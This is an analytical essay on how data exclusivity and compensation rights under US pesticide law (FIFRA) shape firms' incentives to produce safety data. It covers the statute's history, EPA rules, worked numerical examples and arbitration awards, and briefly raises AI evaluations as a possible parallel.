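# Data exclusivity and compensation rights as incentives to generate safety data

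## Why might a firm hold back on safety testing, and what would rights in the results change?

Data exclusivity and data compensation are legal rules about the reuse of safety studies. In many countries, a company must give a regulator evidence about the hazards of a pesticide or medicine before selling it. The company that pays for a study and first submits it is the data submitter. A company that later applies to sell the same substance is the follow-on applicant. For a fixed period, data exclusivity prevents the regulator from using the study to support the later application unless the data submitter agrees. Data compensation lets the regulator use the study if the follow-on applicant pays the data submitter.

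The US pesticide statute, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), uses both rules, with ten years of exclusivity followed by a period of compensation. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, relies on cost sharing, with a twelve-year limit. US and European drug laws mostly use exclusivity. All of these laws rest on the claim that firms will test too little if rivals can use the results for free. It is an open question whether similar rules could encourage AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold.

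It is fairly well documented that firms do little safety testing when nobody requires it. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, the legal scholar Wagner (1997) drew on a National Research Council survey that grouped industrial chemicals by their 1977 production volume. The survey found no toxicity information for 76 to 82 percent of these chemicals, depending on volume. The figure was 38 percent for pesticides and their inert ingredients and 25 percent for drugs and their inactive ingredients, both of which the law generally required firms to test before sale. Firms had tested industrial chemicals made in quantities of a million pounds or more no more often than the rest, which suggests that a lack of revenue was not what held them back. The figures are old, and both the US and the EU have since rewritten their chemicals laws.

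One explanation is that other firms can free-ride on the results. A safety study is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to reuse, so the firm that pays for it bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its competitors. Wagner calls such research a "free good" because once one manufacturer has shown that a substance is safe, every other manufacturer of it benefits without paying. Syed's *Does Pharma Need Patents?* (2025) applies the point to medicines by separating two pieces of information, the compound itself and the evidence that it is safe and works in people. The evidence is the more expensive of the two, with clinical trials accounting for around 70 percent of development costs in the studies that the industry prefers to cite.

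Syed also points out that rivals can free-ride on a firm's safety data largely because the regulator allows it. The regulator requires data, which makes the first firm's study valuable to a rival, and then lets the rival rely on that study for free.

### Secrecy, reliance and publication

Arguments about "protecting data" often conflate three issues: whether a firm keeps a study secret, whether a regulator relies on it to approve a rival's product, and whether someone publishes it.

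Secrecy is the familiar way to protect test results. A study can be a trade secret, meaning information that has commercial value because its holder keeps it from others, and it can stay secret even after a firm gives it to a regulator. According to *To Test or Not to Test*, a history of US chemicals law, companies routinely used the Environmental Protection Agency's duty to protect confidential business information to keep data on health effects from the public.

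A rival can benefit from a firm's study without ever seeing it. A maker of generic drugs shows that its pill contains the same active ingredient as the original and behaves the same way in the body. The agency then uses the original drug's trials, which it already holds, to infer that the copy is safe. Reichman (2009), in *Rethinking the Role of Clinical Trial Data in International Intellectual Property Law*, notes that US and European drug law calls this use by the agency "reliance", whether or not the second firm has access to the data. Secrecy alone therefore doesn't prevent a study from helping a competitor get approved.

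*Compensating Manufacturers Submitting Health and Safety Data to Support Product Registrations* (1986), a note in the *Indiana Law Journal*, summarises the arguments for and against publishing safety data. Disclosure may make it easier for competitors to duplicate a product and so weaken the incentive to develop one. Nondisclosure may slow science, leave buyers uninformed and hide mistakes in the agency's decisions. A statute can require a study to be published and still forbid rivals from using it to register their own products. FIFRA contains both a disclosure provision and limits on reliance. Morten (2026) builds on this separation, proposing that drug companies get patent extensions only if they disclose late-stage data on safety and effectiveness.

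A right over reliance differs from a trade secret because it can survive publication and ends on a set date. It also differs from a patent, which covers an invention and blocks everyone from using it, including someone who arrives at it independently. Data exclusivity covers the regulatory use of a file. Feldman (2016) points out in *Regulatory Property* that other firms remain free to develop the same data themselves. The data submitter doesn't need to have invented anything, since the right, in Reichman's phrase, "protects investment as such".

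Scholars disagree about how much the freedom to repeat the tests is worth. *The Myths of Data Exclusivity* (Lietzan, 2016) argues that exclusivity is a period in which every firm faces the same entry requirement, not a government favour. Each firm must either file full data of its own or pay another company for permission to refer to theirs. Reichman had called running new trials "illusory in practice", because a generic maker without a patent could not charge enough to recover the cost. There is also an ethical objection to repeating human trials for purely commercial reasons. Lietzan and Reichman both describe the law correctly, but they disagree about the economics of repeating the trials.

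### A worked example

Suppose a regulator requires $20m of tests before anyone may sell a new weedkiller. A firm selling it alone would earn $50m before test costs. Two firms would compete on price and earn $15m each.

| Rule | First firm's gain | Rival's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Free reliance, if the first firm tests | $15m − $20m = −$5m | $15m |
| Exclusivity | $50m − $20m = $30m | Stays out |
| Exclusivity, if the rival repeats the tests | $15m − $20m = −$5m | $15m − $20m = −$5m |
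| Compensation, rival pays half | $15m − $10m = $5m | $15m − $10m = $5m |

If a rival can rely on its data for free, the first firm expects to lose $5m and does not test. The rival would gladly enter second, but it has no data to rely on unless another firm tests first. The weedkiller never reaches the market and nobody learns whether it is safe, even though a sole seller could have paid for the tests and had $30m left.

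Exclusivity fixes this. The first firm tests, and the rival, which would lose $5m by repeating the work, stays out. Reichman's complaint holds in this case: the door is open in law and shut in practice. It takes a more competitive product to open it. If two sellers could earn $25m each, the rival would happily spend $20m on its own tests and clear $5m. But then the first firm would have tested under free reliance as well, since it too would have cleared $5m. In a market as symmetrical as this one, the freedom to repeat the tests is useful only where the first firm needed no protection to begin with. (Real markets are less tidy. The first firm usually has a head start, and the second may have lower costs.)

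Compensation also gets the tests done, and the rival enters. Any payment between $5m and $15m, not just half the cost, would leave both firms ahead. With a smaller payment the first firm would still lose money by testing, and with a larger one the rival would stay out. After test costs the two firms together make $10m, against $30m for the sole seller under exclusivity, and the difference goes to buyers through lower prices. But compensation leaves less margin for error than exclusivity. If competition were fiercer and two sellers earned only $8m each, splitting the test costs equally would leave the first firm $2m short and it would not test, while exclusivity would still yield $30m.

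The right has value only if a later firm needs the data. In the example it does, because the regulator will not let anyone sell without them. FIFRA creates the same need. According to EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, an applicant generally has to submit its own data or cite data that someone has already submitted. But if a firm spends $2m on a study that no regulator requires, perhaps on a slow-acting effect that the standard tests miss, its rivals don't have to cite it. They will not pay for it, and forbidding them to cite it does not keep them out of the market, so the right earns the firm nothing. Exclusivity and compensation can therefore make it worthwhile for a firm to meet a testing requirement, but they give it little reason to go beyond one.

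### Reasons for not testing that the rights leave in place

Free riding is only one of the reasons Wagner lists for not testing, and it may not be the main one for products already on sale. Testing is also slow and costly. Buyers tend to assume that products are safe, so a tested product sells no better than an untested one, but a bad result makes a product much harder to sell.

Liability can also discourage testing. In an American lawsuit over a toxic product, the injured person has to prove that the product caused the harm, which takes scientific research. A manufacturer that has done none leaves the plaintiff with little to go on, while one that has tested carefully may have produced the best evidence against itself. Regulation can add to the problem. US statutes typically oblige firms to report adverse findings, and regulators usually respond by demanding more tests or starting a proceeding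 to restrict the product. Firms that must report such findings but have no duty to test therefore have a good reason not to test. Wagner, drawing partly on a study of nine companies, adds that each division may assume another has checked for hazards, and that managers may have moved on before a slow-developing harm appears.

Much of this is inference from how the rules work. Wagner conceded in 1997 that apparently nobody had measured how liability affects testing for harms that are slow to appear. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, extended the argument, citing research, especially in biomedicine, on how corporations have delayed or reduced their liability by controlling the science about their products.

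By contrast, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that firms would often make products safer even without the threat of lawsuits, because their sales may otherwise fall. That seems right for a ladder that collapses, but it is much less convincing for a solvent that causes cancer twenty years later in a small share of the people who handled it, since hardly any customer will connect the illness to the brand. Long, expensive studies exist to find slow, diffuse harms of this kind.

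Rights in data don't address any of this. If the optional $2m study has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a hazard that would cost the firm $50m in lost sales and claims, the study costs the firm $7m on average, with $2m for the work and $5m from the chance of finding the hazard. Even if a rival had to refund the full $2m, the expected $5m loss would remain.

Exclusivity may even strengthen a firm's motive to present its test results favourably. In the weedkiller example, it raises the first firm's loss if a test keeps the product off the market from $15m in sales profit to $50m. Reichman sees a moral hazard whenever drug companies pay for their own trials, because they gain by presenting the results in the best light. A right that pays out only on products that reach the market does not weaken that motive.

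### Three ways to pay for the data

One policy option is exclusivity, under which buyers fund the tests through the higher prices that a temporary sole seller can charge. Syed favours it as a replacement for patents on medicines, partly because it can discourage duplicate trials as well as reward testing. Clinical trials are so expensive that having several firms run the same ones would be very wasteful, and firms that expect a rival to gain exclusivity have a reason to stop theirs.

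The second kind of right is a right to compensation. Under this arrangement, which lawyers call a liability rule or "take and pay", a follow-on applicant can use the first firm's data without permission but must pay for it. This allows earlier competition, but the price is hard to set because somebody has to work out what a study cost and how much of that the first firm has already earned back. *The Protection of Pharmaceutical Test Data* (2006) proposed letting generic firms rely on existing trials if they made reasonable contributions to the cost. Reichman doubted that anyone could establish true drug-development costs, and so preferred a flat percentage of the later firm's sales.

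The third option treats safety data as a public good, something everyone may use once it exists, and pays for it by mandate or with public money. A mandate alone works well when the test is cheap. Wagner proposed that courts presume a product caused the harm if its maker had skipped even minimal screening, and suggested as the minimum a bacterial test that then cost $2,000 to $4,000 per chemical. Free riding hardly matters at that price, but it does at $20m, where a mandate that lets rivals rely on the data for free leads to the outcome in the first row of the table, in which the product never appears. Wagner saw this problem and wanted manufacturers to be able to use copyright to charge for their studies. She thought that a legal duty to test, together with a property right in the results, might create a profitable market in toxicity testing. That was a conjecture, but it rightly puts the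 duty first, since the duty creates the demand that the right then lets someone sell into.

With public funding, safety tests don't have to be paid for through sales. Reichman asks why governments leave trials to the private sector if they are so essential a public good, and proposes that qualified independent scientists run them with a mixture of public funds and industry contributions. Of the three options, only this one also takes testing away from the firm that stands to lose from a bad result. Its weakness is in choosing what to test. The *Indiana Law Journal* note points out that when firms bear the burden of testing, they hurry because they cannot sell until they finish, and they spend money only on products with some prospect of a market. A public programme is under neither pressure. FIFRA already lets a follow-on applicant cite a government-generated study without asking permission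 or paying anyone.

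## How does US pesticide law protect test data?

Under FIFRA, companies that want to rely on a study another company paid for must either wait or pay compensation, a restriction that does not apply to government studies. Congress adopted this arrangement in 1978, after its first attempt, in 1972, largely failed in the courts.

### How Congress arrived at ten and fifteen years

FIFRA began in 1947 as mainly a labelling law. Manufacturers had to register a pesticide with the Secretary of Agriculture before selling it across state lines, but had to supply test data only if the Secretary asked. The Act barred officials from disclosing product formulas. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), however, it had no provision on whether officials could publish a firm's health and safety data or use them in approving a rival's product.

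Congress rewrote the law in 1972, two years after EPA began administering it. Before registering a pesticide, EPA had to find that it would not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", and applicants had to supply more data. The Act also created a compulsory licence, which let EPA use one firm's data to support another firm's application for a similar chemical, provided the second firm offered to pay. If the two firms could not agree on a price, EPA would set it. In *Chevron Chemical Co. v. Costle*, one of the lawsuits that followed, the court described an intense lobbying battle over the Act and counted the licensing clause among its most controversial parts.

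Under an exception to the licence, EPA could not use trade secret data without the submitter's consent, but Congress had not defined "trade secret". EPA took the term to mean formulas and manufacturing processes. Pesticide makers, including Mobay and Chevron, sued for a broader reading and won. The courts held that any data, including health and safety data, could qualify if they met the general definition in American tort law. A 1975 amendment limited the scheme to data that firms had submitted since the start of 1970 but did not change the definition.

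After these rulings, the trade secret exception covered much of the safety data. A firm that kept its studies confidential had a good chance of having them treated as trade secrets. If it succeeded, it could refuse indefinitely to let EPA use them for other applicants. EPA also could not publish much of the evidence behind its decisions. The 1972 Act gave firms a strong reason to keep safety data secret because it made protection against reliance depend on secrecy.

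In 1978 Congress changed US pesticide law so that a study's status as a trade secret no longer affected whether EPA could rely on it. Firms got ten years of exclusive use for data on a new active ingredient (the chemical in a pesticide that kills the pest). For other data submitted since 1970, they got fifteen years of compensation when others cited it. If the firms could not agree on a price, binding arbitration would set it instead of EPA. After the fifteen years, anyone could cite the data for free. A companion provision opened most health and safety data to public release.

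EPA's *Pesticide Programs; Pesticide Registration and Classification Procedures* (1984), the preamble to the rules that carried out the 1978 scheme, described the purpose of exclusive use as encouraging research into "new, more effective, and safer pesticides". Compensation was meant to let firms recover some of their spending on data without keeping competitors out. Neither stated purpose includes getting firms to run more tests than EPA requires.

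Litigation disrupted the new scheme in its early years. In 1979 EPA told most applicants to cite every relevant study in its files and offer to pay for all of them. The industry's trade association challenged this, and in January 1983 a federal court held that EPA could not demand so much. Before EPA had finished writing a replacement, another court declared the whole licensing scheme unconstitutional and barred EPA from letting anyone cite another firm's data without permission. According to EPA, the two decisions brought registration "to a virtual halt" because they left the agency with no usable rules on what data applicants had to supply. Registration resumed under interim procedures that June, and the Supreme Court lifted the ban a year later.

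### Which studies get which protection

The rules are now in section 3(c)(1)(F) of FIFRA (cited in older documents as 3(c)(1)(D)), which appears in the U.S. Code under *Registration of pesticides*. They create three categories of data: exclusive-use, compensable and free to cite. A single study can pass through all three as it ages.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Satisfaction of Data Requirements and Protection of Data Submitters' Rights* sets fairly narrow conditions for exclusive use. The study must concern an active ingredient, or a combination of ingredients, that EPA first registered after 30 September 1978. The firm must have submitted the study to obtain the first registration of a product containing that ingredient or combination, or to add a new use to that registration. For a new combination of old ingredients, only data about the combination itself qualify.

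The ten-year exclusivity period starts on the date of first registration, and later studies do not restart it. In EPA's example, if a firm adds a new use after eight years, the data for that use get two years of exclusivity. Some first registrations are conditional, so EPA lets the product go on sale while certain studies are still under way. Those studies become exclusive when EPA receives them, but only until the original ten years end.

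A second firm that repeats all the tests can claim compensation from later applicants, but it gets no exclusivity, so it can't block them. EPA cited this, along with cost and delay, as a reason few firms would repeat the tests, and described the possibility as theoretical. The agency running the scheme was thus close to Reichman's view in his disagreement with Lietzan over whether the freedom to repeat the tests is worth much.

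Studies that a firm submits to keep an existing product on the market, known as "defensive data", qualify for compensation but not exclusive use. EPA can require such studies through a "data call-in", which orders every company with a registration for a pesticide to produce additional data. Each company then has ninety days to show that it is taking steps to get the data. Companies may run a study jointly and split the cost. EPA can suspend the registration of a company that neither takes steps to get the data nor joins a shared study.

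Without the exception, the first firm to finish a call-in study could deny it to the others and push established competitors out of the market with a test that EPA had demanded from all of them. But the exception also means that exclusivity, the strongest right, covers only data that a firm produces to support its original application or a new use. If a firm decides in year six to investigate a hazard that nobody had thought of when EPA approved the product, the study gets no exclusivity because it supports neither, even though the firm volunteered it.

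Compensable data include defensive studies, studies on older ingredients, and exclusive-use studies whose exclusivity has run out. The fifteen-year compensation period starts when the firm submits the study, not when EPA registers the product, so each study in a product's file can have its own expiry date. Most of the exclusive-use data expire together.

Applicants can cite the remaining data without permission or payment, including studies for which both periods have expired, public literature and government-generated studies. If a company and a government agency jointly paid for a study, EPA allows the company to claim compensation for its share if the company itself submits the study. EPA will not grant exclusive use of such a study, because the company cannot withhold only the part it paid for.

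In 1984, EPA thought there was little danger that free use of public literature would penalize firms for publishing their studies, because journal articles seldom include the raw results it needs to judge a study, especially a long and expensive one. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2014) reports that EPA also refuses to accept a public summary of a registrant's study in place of the study itself, because applicants could otherwise avoid paying by citing EPA's own summaries.

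None of these rights prevents EPA from acting on what it knows about a hazard. Exclusivity and compensation apply when EPA checks whether an applicant has submitted or properly cited the required data. But when EPA decides whether the pesticide's risks are acceptable, it may consider any relevant study, whoever submitted it. If an exclusive study shows that a chemical harms fish, EPA can use the finding against a rival's product without asking permission. I think any such scheme needs this feature, because a regulator would be worse off receiving evidence of harm that it then had to ignore.

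### Longer protection for minor uses

Pesticide makers have little reason to pay for data on small crops, so Congress created two additional rights for "minor uses" in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. A use is minor if US farmers grow fewer than 300,000 acres of the crop. Other uses, including some public health uses such as mosquito control, can qualify if they would not otherwise repay the cost of registration and EPA finds a particular need for them.

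One of the rights lengthens the original exclusive-use period. For every three minor uses that EPA registers in the first seven years of the period, the firm can get one more year, up to a maximum of three years for nine uses. Each use must also meet at least one of four criteria:

- too few effective alternatives are available
- the alternatives pose greater risks to health or the environment
- the pesticide plays a significant part in managing pests' resistance to other products
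- it plays a significant part in an integrated pest management programme.

According to EPA's *Questions and Answers* (2014), a firm must request the extension before the exclusive period ends, preferably at least six months before. EPA can shorten or end the extension if the firm drops the minor uses or isn't marketing the product for them. Crop groups make it easier to qualify, because data on a few representative crops can support registration for a whole group. EPA will count the other minor crops in the group toward the extension if each meets one of the criteria.

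The reward can be worth far more than the firm would earn from sales for the small crops, because it prolongs exclusivity over the firm's data on the ingredient as a whole, including the data a rival would need to sell the product for maize or soya. Suppose a year without a generic competitor is worth $8m to the firm, and registering a minor use costs it $500,000. Registering three uses would then cost $1.5m and bring in $8m, even if growers of those crops bought almost nothing.

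The extension for minor uses is an exception to the general point that data rights give firms little reason to go beyond what the regulator requires. A firm adds these uses voluntarily, to prolong a valuable right it already holds. It doesn't have to do the research itself, because EPA also counts minor uses supported by IR-4, a programme that generates data with government funds. IR-4 studies can therefore help a firm get more exclusivity for its own studies, although they can never be exclusive themselves.

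The second right applies once a registration has no exclusive use left. If a firm then adds a minor use, it gets ten years of exclusivity from the date of submission, but only for new data that relate solely to that use. EPA expects these data to come mostly from residue and metabolism studies. The firm must request exclusivity when it applies for the use. It doesn't need to meet any of the four criteria, and it can claim exclusivity for any number of minor uses. The right lapses if the firm cancels the use or the data later support a use that is not minor.

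### What a follow-on applicant has to do

Many applicants never need to deal with the data submitter. A formulator, which buys a registered active ingredient and mixes it into a finished product, does not have to cite or pay for safety data on that ingredient. The seller has presumably included the cost of the data in its price, and Congress didn't want the buyer to pay twice. The formulator still has to meet the data requirements for its own mixture.

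A firm that makes the active ingredient itself, or buys it from an unregistered source, can choose between two methods. Under the cite-all method, it relies on every pertinent study in EPA's files. It writes to each company on EPA's list of data submitters for that chemical, names its product and active ingredients, and offers to pay whatever compensation the law requires and to begin negotiating the amount. It also gives EPA a general offer to pay, which protects any data submitter missing from the list. If some of the data are still under exclusive use, the firm also needs written permission to cite them, and one refusal makes the cite-all method unavailable.

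Cite-all is simple because the applicant doesn't have to work out which tests its product requires. But the applicant may pay for more studies than required, and it doesn't know in advance how much it will owe.

The selective method takes more paperwork but gives the applicant more control. The applicant lists every data requirement that would apply if its product were new, including tests that EPA requires only in certain circumstances, and shows how it will meet each one. It can submit its own study, cite a particular study with permission or an offer to pay, use public literature, obtain a waiver, or use the cite-all method for that requirement alone. A firm that already owns most of the required data can therefore pay only for the studies it lacks. The selective method is also the only option when a data submitter refuses permission to cite its exclusive studies, because it lets the applicant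 replace them with new ones.

The applicant can sometimes claim a data gap instead, meaning that EPA has no valid study from anyone that would meet the requirement. The applicant may then put off meeting the requirement until EPA also requires the data for similar products. Applicants generally cannot claim a data gap for a new active ingredient, and they cannot claim one for data that EPA needs to judge whether a new use would substantially increase the risk.

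The data-gap rule treats competitors evenly, but a missing study need not delay a copy of an older product. If the incumbent has never done the test, the newcomer usually doesn't have to do it either. If the incumbent fills the gap voluntarily, later applicants will have to pay to cite its study or produce their own. This gives the incumbent some return, which may or may not justify the risk of a bad result.

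The applicant submits two forms. In one, it certifies that it has obtained the necessary permissions and made the necessary offers of compensation. The other, the data matrix, lists who received offers or, under the selective method, shows how the applicant meets each requirement. After registration, EPA makes public a version of the matrix that omits the studies' names and reference numbers.

Applicants could once submit materials such as offers to pay for existing data and proof of data gaps at any time before approval, partly because proving a data gap meant writing to every data submitter and waiting up to sixty days for replies. EPA's *Pesticides; Satisfaction of Data Requirements* (2014) ended the letter requirement and made everything due with the application. Some companies objected that early offers would start disputes over payment before anyone knew which data the product needed.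 Others replied that late offers left data submitters no real chance to oppose an application. EPA concluded that Congress had already settled the timing by requiring complete applications.

EPA can register the product before the firms agree on a price. Exclusive-use data get more protection before registration because later compensation can't restore a lost monopoly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notice of intent to register to original submitters of exclusive use data* generally requires EPA to notify the data submitter at least thirty days before registering a competing product. The submitter can use that time to object that the applicant needed its permission.

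After registration, enforcement depends largely on data submitters watching their competitors. They can petition EPA to cancel a registration, and the procedure depends on whether the applicant made an offer:

- **If it made an offer**, the data submitter can petition at any time on the ground that the applicant has refused to take part in arbitration or an agreed negotiating procedure, or has broken an agreement or an arbitrator's award. If EPA agrees, it must cancel the registration after fifteen days' notice, without a hearing.
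- **If it made no offer**, the data submitter has one year from when EPA makes the registration public. It might argue that the applicant falsely claimed a data gap, left out a requirement or cited an invalid study. EPA then follows its ordinary cancellation procedure, which can include a hearing.

Data submitters must also take part in the negotiations and any arbitration, or they lose their right to payment for that application. These rules prevent an applicant from entering the market and then refusing to pay, or a data submitter from using a price dispute to keep the applicant out.

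### A worked timeline

Suppose a firm submits its studies on a new weedkiller on 1 March 2018, and EPA first registers the active ingredient on 1 March 2020. The firm later submits three more studies. The table shows how long each study is protected, with and without the extension for nine minor uses.

| Study | Submitted | Exclusive until | Compensable until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original studies, no extension | 1 March 2018 | 1 March 2030 | 1 March 2033 |
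| Original studies, nine minor uses | 1 March 2018 | 1 March 2033 | 1 March 2033 |
| New-use study | 1 June 2026 | 1 March 2030, or 2033 with the extension | 1 June 2041 |
| Study for a data call-in | 1 June 2029 | Never exclusive | 1 June 2044 |
| Minor-use study after exclusivity has ended | 1 June 2034 | 1 June 2044 | 1 June 2049 |

Without the extension, the original studies are exclusive for ten years from registration and then compensable for three. Only three years remain because the fifteen-year term runs from submission, and EPA's review took two years before the firm could sell anything. In general, the compensable stage lasts five years minus the time between submission and registration.

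To get the full extension, the firm needs EPA to have registered all nine minor uses, not just received the applications, before 1 March 2027. EPA put the review time for adding minor uses at ten to fifteen months, so the firm would have to apply by late 2025 to be safe. The extension moves the end of exclusivity from 2030 to 2033 but does not change when the firm's right to compensation ends. For the original studies, both periods now end at the same time, and competitors can then use the data without paying. The firm in effect gives up three years of payments for three more years without a competitor relying on its data, which most firms would presumably be glad to do.

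The new-use study reaches EPA more than six years into the exclusive period. If EPA approves the use in June 2027, the study is exclusive for less than three years, or less than six with the extension. It still has its own fifteen-year compensation period, which runs until 2041. From March 2033, a rival could cite the original studies for free but would still have to offer payment for the call-in study. To add the new use to its label, it would also have to pay for the new-use study or run its own.

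The statute and the regulation measure the fifteen years slightly differently. The U.S. Code requires an offer if EPA considers a study in support of a rival's application within fifteen years of the study's submission. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the period runs back from the date of the rival's application. A rival that applied in December 2032 and got its registration in December 2033 would owe an offer for the original studies under the regulation, even though the fifteen years for those studies had ended before EPA decided.

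The later minor-use right, which covers the 2034 study, is small by comparison. By then, other firms can cite the original studies for free and can sell the weedkiller for its original uses if they offer to pay for the call-in study. To add the minor crop before June 2044, they need the data submitter's permission or a study of their own. For the five years after that, an offer to pay is enough.

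## How much must a later pesticide firm pay, and who decides?

FIFRA requires a follow-on applicant to offer compensation for any study still in its fifteen-year compensation period, but it contains no formula for the amount. The two firms negotiate, and if they can't agree, private arbitrators decide. The amount depends heavily on the method the arbitrators choose. In the first arbitration under the 1978 law, splitting the testing costs equally would have cost the later firm about $1.5m, but the method the arbitrators used was likely to cost it ten times as much.

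### From offer to award

A follow-on applicant offers to pay without naming a price. Under the statute, as quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co* (1985), the two firms have ninety days after the data submitter receives the offer to agree on an amount or on a procedure for reaching one. If they do neither, either firm can ask the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, a government agency, to appoint an arbitrator. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Arbitration of pesticide data disputes*, the firm must describe the dispute in its request and state the sum or other remedy it wants. The arbitrators come from the roster of the American Arbitration Association, a private body, and the two firms split the fees equally.

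The arbitrators' decision is final. A court can review it only for "fraud, misrepresentation, or other misconduct", and a firm that alleges any of these must swear to specific instances. EPA can penalise a firm that refuses to cooperate, by declaring the data submitter's claim forfeit or cancelling the follow-on firm's registration, but it cannot set or change the amount of compensation.

Under the 1972 Act, EPA had to set the compensation when firms disagreed. In *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quotes the head of EPA's pesticide office, who told a House hearing in 1977, "We frankly don't know how to do it." The official said the agency had hired a consultant to recommend a formula, but the consultant advised it not to try. EPA proposed a few relevant factors anyway, then withdrew them after widespread criticism.

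The 1972 Act gave some guidance on the amount by calling for "reasonable compensation for producing the test data". In 1978 Congress struck out both "reasonable" and the reference to producing the data, leaving only "compensation". Congress could have chosen a more precise formula. *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA* (Coil, 1986) describes a proposal from the trade association of smaller pesticide makers that would have based payment on the lesser of one and a half times the original cost of the data or the cost of reproducing them, and divided that sum by market share over five years.

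### The rival measures

Suppose a study cost $6m and one follow-on firm wants to rely on it. That firm expects to win 10 percent of the market and earn $4m a year, and it would need two years to run its own study. The table shows what the firm might owe. In the rows with interest, the data submitter is assumed to have paid for the study five years ago.

| Measure | Calculation | Follow-on firm pays |
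|---|---|---|
| Share by market size | 10% of $6m | $0.6m |
| Equal share | Half of $6m | $3m |
| Equal share with interest | Half of $6m plus five years' interest at 5% | $3.8m |
| Equal share with interest and a risk premium | The line above, raised by a third | $5.1m |
| Value of earlier entry | Two years at $4m | $8m |
| Equal share plus value of earlier entry | $3m + $8m | $11m |

The first two measures divide the cost of the study. Small firms tend to prefer a division by market share because they sell less under the approval. The argument for equal shares is that the study gives both firms the same permission to sell, and each is responsible for how well it then sells.

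Interest compensates the data submitter for the time its money was tied up. A risk premium compensates it for having paid before it knew whether the product would succeed, whereas the follow-on firm only needs data on products that did. In 1977 the large manufacturers' trade association complained that competitors would have "no obligations to support the failures". If one in four such investments fails, the firm breaks even only if each success brings in a third more than it cost. The third in the table comes from this calculation.

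The last two measures start from what the follow-on firm gains. Citing the study lets it start selling two years sooner, which is worth $8m to it. This figure depends on how long a repeat would take and hardly at all on the study itself. A $1m study that took two years to repeat would also be worth $8m on this measure.

With the numbers in the table, the choice between a market-share split and an equal split has little effect on the first firm's decision to test. If that firm earns at the same rate on its 90 percent of the market, it makes $36m a year, so it would pay for a required $6m study whether it later got back $0.6m or $3m. The choice of split matters more for a marginal product. If the first firm expected to earn only $5m before paying for the study, it would test under an equal split, which leaves it bearing $3m, but not under a market-share split, which leaves it bearing $5.4m.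 However, an equal split can keep out a marginal rival. A rival that expected to earn only $2m in total would enter for $0.6m but not for $3m.

Payment for earlier entry gives the first firm the strongest incentive, because an $8m payment covers the cost of the study and leaves a $2m profit. It also discourages entry the most. Without a right to cite the study, the follow-on firm would spend $6m repeating it and lose $8m in profit while it waited, a total of $14m. If it has to pay $11m to cite the study, the right saves it only $3m.

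### What arbitrators have awarded

The highest of these measures resembles the award in the first case. Stauffer Chemical made butylate, a weedkiller for maize whose US patent expired in 1976. PPG Industries registered its own butylate by relying on Stauffer's studies. In June 1983, the arbitrators based their award on half of Stauffer's testing costs, the value to PPG of entering the market about five years early, and PPG's "slavish" copying of Stauffer's product labels, which Stauffer had never copyrighted.

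The arbitrators put the testing costs at $2.93m in 1983 dollars, so PPG's half came to $1,465,000. They also ordered PPG to pay a royalty of 15 cents, adjusted for inflation, on every pound of butylate it sold from 1983 to 1992. Coil estimated from the arbitrators' sales forecast that the royalty would total about $14m before inflation. Altogether, PPG would have paid more than five times what the tests had cost Stauffer. Stauffer still said the award was about $50m too low.

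The royalty spared PPG from paying $14m up front for a product that might not sell. But it also added to the cost of every pound, and a seller will usually try to pass that on to its customers. A lump sum is riskier for a firm deciding whether to enter, but once paid, it doesn't affect what the firm charges for the next pound.

Coil thought the award was legally wrong. He argued that Congress had wanted to let smaller firms into the market, and that a payment close to what they would lose by being kept out defeats that purpose. The reports on the 1972 Act referred to sharing the cost of producing data, and an EPA judge who decided two disputes under that Act had refused to award anything like a royalty. The Justice Department also warned Congress in 1977 that compensation could become a way of "pricing data out of reach" of small competitors.

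PPG made a similar argument in court and lost. In June 1986 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Congress had deliberately removed any standard for compensation, so the arbitrators could use whatever formula they thought fit the case. The court refused to consider whether they had misread FIFRA by including some studies that Stauffer first submitted before 1970 and later resubmitted, because a misreading would not be misconduct. I think the court had the stronger legal argument, because it is hard to explain why Congress would delete the words "for producing the test data" if it wanted payment to cover only that. But Coil's economic point still holds, because nothing in FIFRA stops arbitrators from awarding so much that the right to cite a study is worth little.

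Other arbitrators have tied compensation more closely to cost. FMC and Tricon, two sellers of the insecticide ethion, disagreed over how to pay for studies that EPA had required to keep the product on the market. FIFRA explicitly provides for sharing the cost of such studies, so the only question was how to divide it. FMC wanted an equal split and Tricon a split by market share. In an initial decision in January 1985, the arbitrators declined to choose and described both formulas as opening positions in a negotiation. They did rule that the costs should include interest and inflation. If market share was used, they wanted it forecast over the years in which firms in the industry normally write off such costs, since past sales can mislead. The forecast should also include sales in countries that accept a US registration. The two firms then settled.

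A much larger award came in 2001, over the insecticide malathion. Griffin had cited 118 of Cheminova's studies to get its registrations, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C* (2002). Griffin argued that it should pay less because it had a smaller share of the market, and pointed out that a fire at its supplier's plant in Mexico had cut its output. Cheminova replied that Griffin had an equal opportunity to compete, regardless of how much it sold. The three arbitrators agreed with Cheminova. They adjusted the cost of the studies for inflation, divided it almost equally on the basis of "market opportunity", and ordered Griffin to pay $13,264,090 plus interest. (The court's judgment has $13,624,090, apparently because someone swapped two digits.) The near-equal split implies that they valued the studies at roughly $27m, or about $225,000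 each.

Elsewhere, companies have divided data costs by market share. *Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs*, the law firm Taft's account of a 2016 ruling, describes how Drexel cited data from the company that is now Syngenta in order to sell the weedkiller atrazine. After arbitration, the two companies divided the costs by their shares of atrazine sales and agreed to do the same for later studies.

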